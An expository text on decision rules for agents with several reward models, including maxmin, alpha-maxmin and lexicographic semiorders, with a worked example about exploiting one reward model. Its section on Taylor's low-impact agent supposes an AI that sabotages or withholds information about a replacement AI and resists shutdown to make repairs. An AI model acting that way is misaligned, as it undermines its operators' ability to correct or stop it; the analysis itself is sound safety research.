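### Why maxmin can favour a coin toss

Suppose one option scores 10 under the first of two reward models and 0 under the second, while another option scores 0 under the first and 10 under the second. Each option's lowest score is 0. A coin toss between them has an expected score of 5 under both models, so the toss ranks above either option under maxmin. Under expected utility, a toss between two equally good options is as good as each of them, so this ranking violates independence.

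Here, caution leads the agent to choose a random outcome when it could have had a sure one. In the urn, by contrast, the toss removes risk, since the agent's chance of winning becomes 50 per cent whatever the proportion of balls. Cerreia-Vioglio's explanation is that a cautious agent who picks an option outright expects to have picked the wrong one, while a coin toss gives it at least a chance of getting the right one. People sometimes seem to behave this way. Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho covered twenty experiments on whether people are indifferent to mixing, and nearly all found that they are not. Cerreia-Vioglio reports that in half of the experiments, most violations of indifference were consistent with a liking for mixtures.

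The advantage exists only before the coin lands. Afterwards the agent holds an option whose lowest score is 0, and by the same reasoning it would like to toss again, so it has to commit to the result in advance.

Randomising between options can raise the lowest expected score only if the options get their lowest scores under different models. In the original table, every option scores lowest under C, and Even is best under C, so randomising gains nothing. On the range-normalised scale, maxmin without randomising picks Mixed, with a lowest score of 0.40. An agent that may randomise can get an expected score of about 0.59 under all three models by sending Push 41 per cent of the time, Even 44 per cent and Mixed 15 per cent.

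So the agent again chooses Push, the reply that exploits A, in two out of five conversations. Push's high score under A offsets the low scores of Even and Mixed there, while Even and Mixed compensate for Push's low scores under B and C. A developer who adopts maxmin to stop the agent exploiting one model may want to rule out randomising, or take the minimum at a different point in the calculation.

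A maxmin agent that may randomise behaves like an averaging agent whose probabilities for the models an opponent has chosen. The best lowest score it can achieve equals the best mean score under the least favourable probabilities. In this example, those probabilities are roughly 48 per cent for A, 27 for B and 25 for C, at which Push, Even and Mixed all have the same mean. Von Neumann proved the general result in his work on game theory.

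### The lowest average and the average lowest

Suppose a language model's policy (its way of answering prompts) scores 10 and 0 under two reward models on one prompt, and 0 and 10 on another. If we average over the prompts first, the policy averages 5 under each reward model, so the minimum is 5. If we take the minimum on each prompt first, we get 0 both times, so the average is 0.

In symbols, the two quantities are minᵢ E[Rᵢ] and E[minᵢ Rᵢ]. The first is never smaller than the second, and they are equal when the same model gives the lowest reward in every case.

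Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule and Maccheroni's both compute an expected utility for each member of the set and then take the lowest. Cautious expected utility also averages first, then takes the lowest of the equivalent sums of money. Eisenstein and colleagues instead take the minimum across an ensemble of reward models for each reply, and training then raises the average of these minimums. Machine learning papers often describe both maximising the lowest average and maximising the average minimum as "worst-case" optimisation, although the two can recommend opposite policies.

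Maximising the average lowest score is equivalent to building one new reward model, m(o) = minᵢ Rᵢ(o), and maximising its expected value. An agent that does this satisfies independence and gains nothing from a coin toss. In the example above, the toss would score 0, as would every other option. But m is still a proxy, and the agent can over-optimise it where all the models in the set are wrong.

Which version gives a guarantee depends on how the models can fail. If one of the two is correct on every prompt, the policy's true reward averages 5, as the lowest average indicates. If the first model is correct on some prompts and the second on others, the policy's true reward may be 0 on both prompts, because it may have exploited a different model on each. The average lowest score allows for this, but it also rejects policies that would have been fine under a less adverse pattern of failures.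 Reward models for language often seem to fail on particular kinds of reply, which favours taking the minimum for each reply when the aim is to prevent exploitation.

### A low-impact agent

Some researchers want to use worst-case reasoning to limit what a powerful AI system does at all. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, describe the aim of low impact as an AI that won't modify the world extensively, even if its goal is simple or dangerous. Jessica Taylor, a researcher on AI safety, proposed a design that pursues this aim with maxmin. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

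min { E[ v(X) | O; π ] : v ∈ V }

where V is a set of utility functions, X is the outcome, and O is information about the world that the designers supply. The design uses a status-quo zero, with shutting down at once as the reference option. If no policy improves on that under every function in V, the agent can secure 0 by shutting down.

In the running example, with Idle as the shutdown option, the agent sends Even. If we add a fourth model with scores of 5 for Push, −1 for Even, −2 for Mixed and 0 for Idle, only Push still has a positive minimum score, so the agent sends Push instead.

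Conditioning on O matters because the rule maximizes the lowest of several expected values, each of which is an average over possible worlds. Without O, the agent could include worlds that the designers know are not theirs. It might then accept a policy that does better on one reward function and worse on another in the real world, because the reverse would happen in other worlds. The guarantee also depends on how much the agent knows. A policy that looks harmless given O may still be harmful given something the designers remember but never wrote down, and they can't write down everything. The zero point is also hard to calculate, since it depends on the expected future without the agent, including whether people go on to build a better AI.

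An agent of this kind tends to prefer things as they are. *Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) attributes the same tendency in people to caution combined with doubt about which utility function to use. That combination explains the endowment effect, in which people demand more to give up an object than they would pay to get it. A cautious person unsure what a mug is worth will assume a low value when buying and a high one when selling.

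#### Paralysis

If V contains both v and −v, any policy that gains under one loses under the other. No policy has a minimum above 0, so the agent may as well shut down. Taylor acknowledges this, but notes that the maxmin policy's expected score under each function is at least as high as the score for shutting down. Three models whose scores always add up to zero or less cause the same problem, even if no two are exact opposites, because the lowest of three numbers can't exceed their mean.

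How much this matters depends on where the set comes from. Opposites are unlikely if designers pick a few sensible models by hand, but likely in new environments if they include every reward function that fits the data. In the earlier example, where the expert's action leads to X or Y, a reward of −995 for X fits the data as well as 1,005 does. An agent that keeps all these candidates will refuse any action that leads only to X, unless shutting down would be as bad. Designers must then discard some candidates, and the safety of the design depends on which ones they discard.

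#### Resources for the hardest model

Maxmin can also spend most of the agent's resources on whichever model is hardest to satisfy. Setting each model's zero at the status quo prevents this when the cause is that one model's scores are all far below the others. But one model's score may still be much harder to raise from zero. Suppose an hour of effort can raise A by 1 point, B by 1 point or C by a tenth of a point, and the agent has 120 hours. Maxmin spends 10 hours on A, 10 on B and 100 on C, so that all three reach 10.

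This may be the right way to divide the time if C's points are worth as much as A's. If C's unit is arbitrary, the division is too, since multiplying C by 10 would give each model 40 hours. One suggested remedy is a *soft minimum*, a smooth average that gives more weight to the lowest scores. Another is a rule that is close to an average while the agent has few resources and approaches maxmin as the agent gains more. Either would make the division less extreme, but neither determines what C's unit should be.

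#### Protecting a mistake

Suppose one function in V is a mistake, and the agent predicts that people will notice and build a second AI without that function. The mistaken function gives the second AI a low score, so the agent may seem to have a reason to stop people from building it, or to alter it so that it also pursues the mistaken goal.

The status quo already includes people building the second AI. Every function measures change from that baseline, so the agent loses nothing by letting them continue. Sabotage would make things worse according to the second AI's utility function. If that function is in V, sabotage has a negative minimum utility, so the agent won't choose it.

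The reply depends mostly on the condition at the end. People who discover a mistake in V may also discover that V never contained the right function, in which case the reply offers no protection. Even when the condition holds, the agent has no reason to help people find the mistake. Pointing it out early would make the second AI arrive sooner, which is a loss under the mistaken function, so the agent would keep quiet.

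#### Adding a goal

An agent that only avoids losses may do very little, so Taylor considers giving it a goal u as well. It then maximises

ε · E[u(X)] + min { E[v(X)] : v ∈ V }

with a small positive ε. (For simplicity, this leaves out the conditions on O and π.) If u also has its zero at shutdown, shutting down scores 0 overall, so the agent won't choose a policy with a negative total. The expected loss under any v is therefore at most ε times the expected gain in u. With ε at 0.1, an expected gain of 30 points in u could justify an expected loss of up to 3 points under some v.

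By the time the agent learns that u was wrong, it may have lowered some of the functions in V while pursuing u. Its best next step may be to raise the lowest ones again, even though its operators would prefer it to shut down. Taylor regards this as potentially quite dangerous, since the operators may not trust the agent's calculations enough to let it carry out the repairs.

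## Alpha-maxmin: weighing the worst case against the best

Suppose a policy scores 20, 10 and −1 under three reward models whose zeros are at the status quo. A maxmin agent turns it down because one model counts it as a slight loss, and nothing above the lowest score can make up for that. Alpha-maxmin restores some willingness to act by giving weight to the highest score as well:

V(a) = α · minᵢ Sᵢ(a) + (1 − α) · maxᵢ Sᵢ(a)

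Here α is a number from 0 to 1. At α = 1 the rule is maxmin, and at α = 0 the agent chooses the option with the highest score under any single model. The policy above is worth 20 − 21α, so the agent prefers it to the status quo whenever α is below about 0.95. An agent with α = 0.9 accepts a possible loss of 1 point if the possible gain is more than 9 points.

The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed the rule, which many authors call the Hurwicz criterion, in a 1951 discussion paper for the Cowles Commission. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), a post on the philosophy blog M-Phi, he had in mind decisions for which the evidence is too sparse to support any probabilities.

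Some authors use α for the weight on the worst case, others use it for the weight on the best, and sometimes a single author does both. The follow-up post, *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* (2020), describes α as the weight on the worst case, but its formula applies α to the best case. An α of 0.9 could therefore put most of the weight on either case, so it isn't safe to reuse a value without checking the formula it came from.

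Economists use the rule partly because people aren't consistently cautious. Hill (2021) discusses an example from Ellsberg in *Beyond Uncertainty Aversion*. People regularly prefer betting on an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls to betting on one with unknown proportions. But Ellsberg thought many would prefer the unknown urn if there were ten colours instead of two. An agent with α = 0.8 that treats every proportion as possible has both preferences. If a win is worth 100, a bet on the unknown urn is worth 20 however many colours there are, while a bet on the known urn is worth 50 with two colours and 10 with ten. The agent therefore prefers the uncertain bet only when the known odds are poor.

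### What the best-case term rewards

In the running example, Push is worth 30 − 29α, Even 8 − 2α, Mixed 12 − 9α and Idle 0.

| α | Push | Even | Mixed | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 8 | 12 | Push |
| 0.5 | 15.5 | 7 | 7.5 | Push |
| 0.8 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 4.8 | Push |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.2 | 3.9 | Even |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | Even |

Push and Even tie at α = 22/27, or about 0.81. The agent sends Push below that value and Even above it. An agent that puts four-fifths of its weight on the worst case therefore still picks Push, the reply that exploits A.

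Mixed doesn't win at any α. Push, Even and Mixed all get their highest score from A and their lowest from C, so the rule compares these three by a weighted average of their scores from A and C. B, the only model that ranks Mixed first, doesn't affect the comparison.

Each extra point from an option's most favourable model adds 1 − α to the option's value. A high score from one model also helps under the averaging rule, but each model's weight shrinks as the set grows. With 25 equally probable models, each has a weight of 0.04 in the mean, whereas alpha-maxmin with α = 0.8 gives the highest score a weight of 0.2. A larger set also makes it more likely that some model overrates the option, and the most favourable model can differ between options. An agent that searches through many drafts therefore gains by finding a reply that at least one model overrates, which a cautious rule should discourage.

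The best-case term doesn't prevent paralysis when the reward models are exact opposites, either. If the set consists of v and −v, a policy that scores s under one scores −s under the other, and its value is (1 − 2α)·|s|. If α is above one half, every policy that changes anything has a negative value, and the agent shuts down, as it might under maxmin. If α is below one half, the value grows with |s|, so the agent takes the most drastic policy it can find, in either direction.

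### Why the middle scores drop out

Suppose B's score for Push rises from 2 to 29. Two of the three models now give the reply very high scores, but its value under alpha-maxmin stays the same at every α. The new Push is at least as good as the old one under every model and better under one, yet the agent is indifferent between them, a defect that alpha-maxmin shares with maxmin.

Hurwicz had an argument that a rule without probabilities must behave this way. Put in terms of reward models, his conditions are:

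- The agent's ranking is transitive.
- An option that scores at least as high under every model is at least as good, and one that scores higher under every model is better.
- It makes no difference which model gives which score.
- If two models agree with each other about each of two options, merging them into one model doesn't change how the options compare.

Suppose one option scores (1, 1, 30) under three models and another scores (30, 30, 1). The first two models score each option identically, so we can merge them, which leaves (1, 30) and (30, 1). These differ only in which model gives which score, so the agent is indifferent between the two options. It is therefore also indifferent between (1, 1, 30) and (1, 30, 30), which is (30, 30, 1) in another order. If x is between 1 and 30, an option that scores (1, x, 30) is at least as good as (1, 1, 30) and no better than (1, 30, 30), so it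 ties with both.

The conditions contradict one another if we strengthen the second slightly, so that an option wins when it is better under one model and no worse under the rest. The stronger condition makes (1, 30, 30) beat (1, 1, 30). Johan Gustafsson reached the same result independently and takes it as a reason to reject the condition about merging.

For reward models, whether merging makes sense depends on where the set came from. If a developer trains 25 models from different random seeds and 24 of them like a reply, that count is some evidence in the reply's favour, even though the models may share errors, and merging the 24 discards it. If the set instead contains every reward function that fits the data, the number that agree may depend only on how someone chose to list them, and Hurwicz's condition is much more plausible.

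One repair is to put a weight on every rank. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* sorts an option's scores from lowest to highest and takes

V(a) = α₁·S₍₁₎(a) + … + αₙ·S₍ₙ₎(a)

where S₍₁₎ is the lowest score, S₍ₙ₎ is the highest and the weights sum to 1. With weights of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, Push is worth 4.6, Even 6.9 and Mixed 8.1, so Mixed finally wins. An option that improves under one model and worsens under none now always gains value, provided that all the weights are positive. But that includes the weight on the highest score, so the incentive to find one enthusiastic model shrinks without disappearing.

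(The post derives this rule from conditions of its own, one of which is too strong as printed. It requires that adding equally good options to equally good options preserves indifference. Since (1, 0) and (0, 1) tie, adding (1, 0) to each would make (2, 0) tie with (1, 1), which happens only if the weights are equal. The derivation goes through if the condition covers only options whose scores put the models in the same order.)

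### Separating alpha from the size of the set

An agent may place a low value on an uncertain bet because it gives the worst case a lot of weight or because it considers a wide range of cases possible, and it's often impossible to tell which from its choices.

The maxmin agent in the earlier urn example considered every chance of red from 30 to 70 per cent, and assigned a value of 30 to a bet that pays 100. Hill points out that an agent with α = 0.7 that considers every chance from 0 to 100 per cent makes the same choices. It values the bet at 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 100, which is also 30. An agent with α = 0.8 that considers chances from about 17 to 83 per cent also makes these choices.

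In *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (working paper 2002, published 2004), Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci tried to recover the set of probability distributions first. They say that an agent *unambiguously* prefers act f to act g if the preference survives mixing both acts, in any proportion, with any third act. They prove that an agent has this preference exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility as g under every distribution in some set, and they interpret the set as the uncertainty the agent perceives. A separate coefficient between 0 and 1, which may vary from act to act, then measures the agent's aversion to that uncertainty. For a given set, maxmin is the most averse rule possible.

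They also discuss axioms for a fixed α. But Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2011), in *The [alpha]-MEU model*, proved that when there are finitely many states, alpha-maxmin preferences satisfy those axioms only if α is 0 or 1. The urn example suggests why. Mixing tests use only the agent's choices, which are the same whether the agent considers 30 to 70 per cent with α = 1 or 0 to 100 per cent with α = 0.7, so the tests return the narrower set in both cases.

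In *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020) show that if the agent considers more than one distribution, its choices determine whether α is above or below one half. Several values of α within that half may fit the same choices, each with its own set of distributions. In *α-Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, Hartmann (2021) shows that the values that fit form a closed interval, which runs from 0.7 to 1 in the urn example. He also gives axioms for each fixed α other than one half.

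Frick and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by asking the agent for a second ranking, which contains only the comparisons it considers beyond dispute. An agent that thinks the chance of red could be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent places a bet on red above a sure 25 in this second ranking, but one that thinks it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent does not.

The main condition connects the undisputed ranking to the ranking that guides the agent's choices. Act f is *more secure* than g if f is indisputably at least as good as every sure outcome that g indisputably matches. It has *more potential* than g if every sure outcome that is indisputably at least as good as f is also indisputably at least as good as g. When f is both more secure and has more potential, the agent must like it at least as much as g. This condition and standard conditions on each ranking all hold exactly when the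 agent follows alpha-maxmin over the same set of distributions that generates the undisputed ranking. The set is then unique, and α is also unique unless nothing is in dispute.

Hill instead adds prospects whose chances are known only to lie in a stated range. If an agent is indifferent between a ticket with a known 30 per cent chance of winning and one whose chance is entirely unknown to it, its α is 0.7. To find the set, we look for a stated range that matches the agent's attitude to some real event. In Hill's example, Ann is indifferent between betting that the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates and betting on red from an urn of 100 balls, at least 25 of them red and at least 25 blue. She is also indifferent between betting against the rise and betting on blue, so her range for the event is 25 to 75 per cent. The method assumes that Ann applies the same α to stated ranges and to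 her own ignorance.

### From probabilities to reward models

These results all assume one utility function and many probability distributions. The formula is just as easy to calculate with many utility functions, once they share a zero and a unit, but its justification doesn't automatically carry over.

Frick and colleagues require the undisputed ranking to cover every pair of sure outcomes, so that any difficulty in comparing acts comes from doubt about the facts. Reward models break this condition because they rank sure outcomes differently. One could try replacing the sure outcomes in the condition with outcomes that every model scores alike, as in Maccheroni's theorem. If all the models gave one outcome 0 and another 10, lotteries between the two would give a common scale for measuring security and potential. Frick and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover that case, which would need its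 own proof.

The trade-off between α and the size of the set carries over, and it becomes more severe. For example, a wider set built from models A, B and C could contain 1.5X − 0.5Y for every pair of models X and Y, including a model paired with itself. Push's lowest score in the wider set is 1.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 30 = −13.5, and its highest is 1.5 × 30 − 0.5 × 1 = 44.5. With α = 0.7, its value is 3.9, the same as under the original set with α = 0.9. Every other option also has the same value in both cases. In the urn, widening the set could lower α only to 0.7 because a probability can't be negative, but scores have no such limit, so a wide enough set can reproduce the same choices with any α between 0.5 and 0.9.

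A developer who picks both the set and α doesn't need to infer either, but whether an α of 0.9 is cautious depends on the set. In the running example, Push stops winning at an α of 0.81. If C is dropped, Push stops winning at 0.72, and Mixed wins above that point.

Alpha also determines whether the agent prefers to randomise. In the earlier coin-toss example, where each option scores 10 under one model and 0 under the other, each is worth 10(1 − α) and the toss is worth 5. An agent with α above one half tosses the coin, while one with α below one half prefers to pick an option outright because its best-case score is 10 rather than 5.

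### Bounding the scores

A defender of the rule can reply that the trouble with Push comes from the size of A's score, and that the developer should cap every score in advance. With a cap of 12, Push scores 12, 2 and 1. It ties with Mixed on the best case and loses on the worst, so it can't win at any α above 0. The agent sends Mixed if α is below 4/7 and Even if it is above.

The bound also provides a guarantee. If all scores lie between L and H, the lowest score of the chosen option is at most

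(1 − α)·(H − L)

below the best lowest score available. To see why, let y be the lowest score of maxmin's choice and x that of alpha-maxmin's. The first option is worth at least y, and the second at most αx + (1 − α)H. Since the second option won, y − x can't exceed (1 − α)(H − x). With scores from 0 to 12 and α = 0.9, the agent gives up at most 1.2 points of guaranteed score in exchange for a better best case. Without a cap, no fixed α below 1 gives such a limit, because a high enough score from A would make Push win.

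The cap has to be close to the scores of sound replies. With a cap of 20, Push still wins for any α below about 0.71. But a low cap removes real merit along with errors. If A's score of 30 for Push is correct, a cap of 12 removes 18 points that Push deserves.

A cap on scores is useful only if it stays fixed while the agent searches. Rescaling each model's scores to run from 0 to 1 bounds them automatically, and this works well in the running example. Push, Even and Mixed each score 1 under some model, so the best-case terms cancel and Mixed wins at every α above 0. But this bound moves with the outlier, so a high enough score from A makes Push win again, as under maxmin.

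A fixed cap still leaves an incentive to exploit a model. An agent that searches widely will find many replies that reach the cap under at least one model. These replies all have the same best-case term, so the rule ranks them by their lowest score, as maxmin does. No model scores the reply Even above 8, so its best-case term is 4(1 − α) points lower than theirs, merely because no model overrates it. With α = 0.9 the difference is only 0.4 points, but it still favours the replies that deserve more suspicion.

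### Choosing a value for alpha

Raising α never lowers the worst-case score of the option chosen from a given list, so α measures caution in a straightforward sense. Hill finds a similar pattern in a standard investment problem, where an investor with a higher α invests less in the uncertain asset.

A developer could use Hill's tickets to measure α for the people the agent serves. Someone who values a ticket with a wholly unknown chance of winning the same as one with a 10 per cent chance has an α of 0.9. But this measures their attitude to missing facts, and they might want more or less caution when the doubt is about what is good.

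With bounded scores, the guarantee offers a more direct method. If the developer will sacrifice at most d points of guaranteed score, then α must be at least

1 − d / (H − L)

For a sacrifice of 1 point, the value is about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 12 and about 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 30. Calculating it requires a judgement of what a point is worth, but not of how pessimistic the agent should be.

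Tuning α on examples is riskier. A developer who decides from the four replies in the running example that Push is unacceptable might set α to 0.85, which is enough to make Even win. If a wider search then finds a reply similar to Push that A scores at 100, the agent will send that reply, because Even beats it only when α is above about 0.95.

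## Lexicographic semiorders: models in order of priority, with thresholds

Averaging, maxmin and alpha-maxmin all compare points from one reward model with points from another. An agent can avoid this comparison by consulting its models in order of priority, using each one only if the earlier ones don't determine the choice.

### Strict priority

In the simplest version, the agent uses a later model only to choose between options that all the earlier models score exactly the same, just as a dictionary uses a later letter only to order words whose earlier letters match. No model in the running example gives two replies the same score, so the agent sends the reply that the first model scores highest. That is Push if A comes first, Mixed if B does and Even if C does.

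This rule violates only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, the one that forbids preferences from jumping when probabilities change slightly. Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent's ranking of lotteries meets the other conditions (it is complete, transitive and satisfies independence) exactly when the agent can give each lottery a list of expected utilities and rank the lotteries by comparing their lists in dictionary order. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates this theorem.

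They then add a condition meant for safety-critical systems. Some outcome o† is so bad that

ε·o† + (1 − ε)·p ≺ q

for every ε above 0, where p and q are any lotteries that exclude o†, and ≺ means "is worse than". Even a one-in-a-billion chance of o† makes an option worse than every safe one. Such an agent first compares options by their probability of avoiding o† and uses expected reward only to break ties. In their illustration, an agent with four steps to take gives up a high reward when the route to it is less safe, but goes for the higher reward when both routes are equally safe.

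Shakerinava and colleagues also extend the theorem to agents that collect rewards over time. If past events don't affect preferences about the future, the value of an event e followed by a sequence of events s is

u(e·s) = r(e) + Γ(e)·u(s)

where r(e) is a list of rewards in order of priority and Γ(e) is a matrix that takes the place of the usual discount factor. They report that the best policies in this setting keep many convenient properties of ordinary reinforcement learning, which policies that maximise one reward under limits on others do not.

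Strict priority is hard to defend when differences are tiny because, as Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) point out in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, it lets a marginal advantage on the most important attribute outweigh any advantage on the rest. They think the rule can still be useful when differences are never marginal. They compare two Samsung phones, one with 64 gigabytes of storage for $479.99 and one with 128 gigabytes for $599.99, so a buyer who puts price first gives up storage to save $120 rather than a few cents. Similarly, a reward model that only checks whether a reply contains a password could sensibly come first, because its differences are never marginal and most replies would tie, which leaves the choice to the other models. But most learned reward models give finely graded scores, so two replies hardly ever tie. With such a model first, strict priority amounts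 to maximising one proxy and ignoring the others.

### A threshold for each model

Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, describes an employer who considers intelligence far more important than experience but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. The employer hires the applicant with the higher IQ score if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise hires the more experienced applicant.

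The employer's ranking by intelligence is a *semiorder*. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, introduced semiorders to describe people who can't perceive every difference in utility. For a finite list of options, a ranking is a semiorder if there is a score f and a threshold t of at least 0 such that x ranks above y exactly when

f(x) > f(y) + t

*Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2012) gives the equivalent conditions on the ranking itself. No option ranks above itself. If x ranks above y and w ranks above z, then x ranks above z or w ranks above y. And if x ranks above y and y above z, any fourth option ranks below x or above z.

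In a semiorder, someone can be indifferent between each option in a chain and the next, yet prefer one end of the chain to the other. For example, 401 cups of coffee might range from one cube of sugar to five, each with a hundredth of a cube more than the one before. Someone may prefer the first cup to the last without being able to tell any cup from the next.

A lexicographic semiorder applies one semiorder after another. Option a beats option b if

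Sᵢ(a) > Sᵢ(b) + tᵢ

for the first model i whose scores for the two differ by more than its threshold tᵢ. If no model's scores differ by that much, the agent is indifferent.

Suppose the priority is B, C, A and every threshold is 3. Under B, Mixed scores 7 points above Push and 9 above Idle, so it beats both. It scores only 2 points above Even, which is within the threshold, so the agent turns to C. Under C, Even leads Mixed by exactly 3 points, which is also within the threshold. Under A, Mixed leads Even by 4, so Mixed wins. If A comes first instead, Push beats Mixed by 18 points and Even by 22, and B and C have no influence. With these thresholds, Mixed wins in all four orders that don't start with A.

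For reward models, the natural threshold is the size of the model's error. If B's comparisons are often wrong by 3 points, a 2-point lead for Mixed over Even gives little reason to choose Mixed, and C's scores may be more informative. Tversky likewise finds the rule particularly appealing when scores are unreliable.

One objection is that small differences are weak evidence, and weak evidence adds up. Suppose nine models each score reply a 2 points above reply b, with independent errors in these differences that have a standard deviation of 3 points. Any one difference could easily be noise, but the error of their average has a standard deviation of only 1 point, so together they are fairly good evidence for a. Under a lexicographic semiorder with thresholds of 3 points, none of the nine counts, and the choice depends on a tenth model. In four studies of choices between gambles, Birnbaum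 (2010) tested whether two differences that are each too small to decide a choice can reverse it together, and found that most people do combine them.

Thresholds on expected scores also allow risks of rare disasters. A 1 per cent chance of losing 200 points under B lowers the expected score by 2, which is within the threshold, so the agent may accept the risk for a modest gain under C. An agent that takes many such risks will probably suffer the loss eventually.

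### Cycles and stepwise erosion

The more familiar objection is that the rule can produce cycles. Suppose two models, each with a threshold of 3, score three options:

| Option | Top model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 10 |
| y | 2 | 5 |
| z | 4 | 0 |

The top model's scores for x and y differ by only 2, so the choice depends on the second model, and x beats y. For the same reason, y beats z. But z scores 4 points higher than x under the top model, which exceeds the threshold, so z beats x.

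The threshold causes the cycle only when there is a second model. *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World* (2015) credits the economist Yew-Kwang Ng with the general result that ignoring small differences makes only indifference intransitive when there is one criterion, as with the coffee, but can make strict preferences form a cycle when there are several.

Tversky showed that people could be led into such cycles. He offered students gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 in steps of 1/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00 in steps of 25 cents. He expected some of them to ignore small differences in probability and choose between neighbouring gambles by prize, but to choose by probability when the gambles were far apart. He selected eight of the 18 students because their first answers fitted this pattern. Six of them then chose in cycles over five weekly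 sessions, and the result was statistically significant for five of the six.

Later researchers doubt that such cycles are common in people. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider Tversky's data and argue that unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences is lacking. Birnbaum found that very few people had the cycles that a variant of the lexicographic semiorder predicts. But an agent programmed to follow the rule will have cyclic preferences whenever its options are spaced like x, y and z.

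If the agent compares two of the options and then compares the winner with the third, the third always wins, so the order of comparison determines the choice. The agent could also become a "money pump". If it holds z and will pay a small fee for each improvement, it pays to get y, pays again to get x, and pays a third time to get z back.

An agent can do badly without completing the cycle. Suppose it keeps one draft and replaces it whenever a new draft wins the comparison. Starting from z, it accepts y and then x, and the top model's score falls from 4 to 2 to 0. Each loss is within the threshold. The agent would return to z if it could compare z with x, but it has already discarded z. Twenty more steps of the same size would lower the top model's score to −40.

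Tversky gives the example of someone about to buy a basic car for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible difference. A radio costs another $47 and power brakes another $64, and with other extras the buyer ends up with a $2,593 car. He may then prefer the basic car, because the extras together aren't worth $504 to him.

Tversky doubted that such behaviour was necessarily irrational. Comparing complicated options takes effort and people make mistakes, so a simple rule that occasionally produces circular preferences might serve them better than a consistent one they can't apply accurately. But he noted that anyone who uses the simple rule assumes that the world isn't designed to exploit it. That assumption is doubtful for an agent that searches through thousands of drafts, because the search can find a long series of small losses even if nobody intends it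 to.

### Eliminating options model by model

Manzini and Mariotti avoid cycles by considering the whole list of options at once. The agent starts with all the options and, for each model in turn, keeps only those within the threshold of the best one left:

Kᵢ = { a ∈ Kᵢ₋₁ : Sᵢ(a) ≥ Mᵢ − tᵢ }

Here K₀ is the full list, Kᵢ contains the options left after model i, and Mᵢ is model i's highest score for any option in Kᵢ₋₁.

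In this example, the priority order is B, C, A, and each threshold is 3. The highest score under B is 9, and the agent eliminates Push and Idle because they score more than 3 points lower. Under C, Even scores 6 and Mixed scores 3, so both remain. Under A, Mixed scores 12 and Even scores 8, so the agent eliminates Even and sends Mixed.

When the agent chooses by elimination, the option it picks in a single decision can be at most t₁ points below the best available under the top model, however many models follow. From x, y and z, the agent first eliminates x, which is 4 points below z under the top model, and then eliminates z under the second model, so it chooses y.

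But if only x and y are on offer, both survive the first round and the agent chooses x. So z affects the choice between x and y even though the agent doesn't choose z. Manzini and Mariotti show that this can happen even when each criterion only sorts options into good, neutral and bad, and a good option eliminates only bad ones. In their example, the agent chooses x from {x, y, z} but z from {x, z}. They also prove that, with enough such criteria, the rule can reproduce any pattern of choices between pairs of options. We therefore can't predict much about how an agent using a lexicographic semiorder will behave without knowing the criteria and their order.

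The size of the threshold matters too, and a larger one isn't always more cautious. With the order B, C, A and the same threshold for every model, elimination gives these results:

| Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 2 | Mixed |
| From 2 to just below 3 | Even |
| From 3 to just below 4 | Mixed |
| From 4 to just below 7 | Mixed or Even (tie) |
| From 7 to just below 18 | Push |

When the threshold is below 2, B's scores alone determine the choice. From 2 to 3, B's scores for Mixed and Even are too close to separate them, but C's are far enough apart, and from 3 to 4 only A's are. At 7, neither B's scores nor C's eliminate Push any longer, and the rule selects the option A scores highest. A developer who distrusts all three models and raises every threshold to 7 therefore lets A, the model with the most extreme scores, determine the choice.

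Like pairwise comparison, elimination over-optimises the top model. If A comes first, an agent that writes a thousand drafts keeps only those within 3 points of A's highest score. After a search that wide, A may overrate every draft that is left for B and C to score. If B comes first, A's score can't save Push, but the agent is exposed to B's errors in the same way.

A wide threshold for A helps only while Push's lead over Mixed under A stays within it. If A comes first with a threshold of 18 and the other thresholds stay at 3, Mixed survives A's round and B's round eliminates Push, so the agent sends Mixed. If A's score for Push rises from 30 to 31, Push is the only reply left after the first round.

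### Capping each model at a sufficient level

The alternative is to decide in advance how high a score is high enough. The agent replaces each score Sᵢ(a) with

min( Sᵢ(a), cᵢ )

where cᵢ is a cap, and then applies strict priority to the capped scores. Gábor and colleagues proposed this for reinforcement learning in 1998 under the name thresholded lexicographic ordering, though the threshold there is a level of score and not a difference between scores.

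Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, contrast a cap with *slack*, which Wray and colleagues introduced in 2015. Slack limits how far a result may fall short of the best achievable one, and works like the elimination rule. A traveller with slack might accept a journey at most 20 per cent slower than the fastest one, whereas a traveller with a cap wants to arrive within 30 minutes and doesn't care about arriving sooner.

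Suppose the order is A, B, C, with A capped at 8 and B at 7. Push, Even and Mixed all reach 8 under A, so they tie. Even and Mixed reach 7 under B, but Push scores only 2, so the agent rules it out. Under C, Even scores 6 and Mixed scores 3, so the agent sends Even. Although A has top priority, raising Push's score under A to 1,000 would not change the result.

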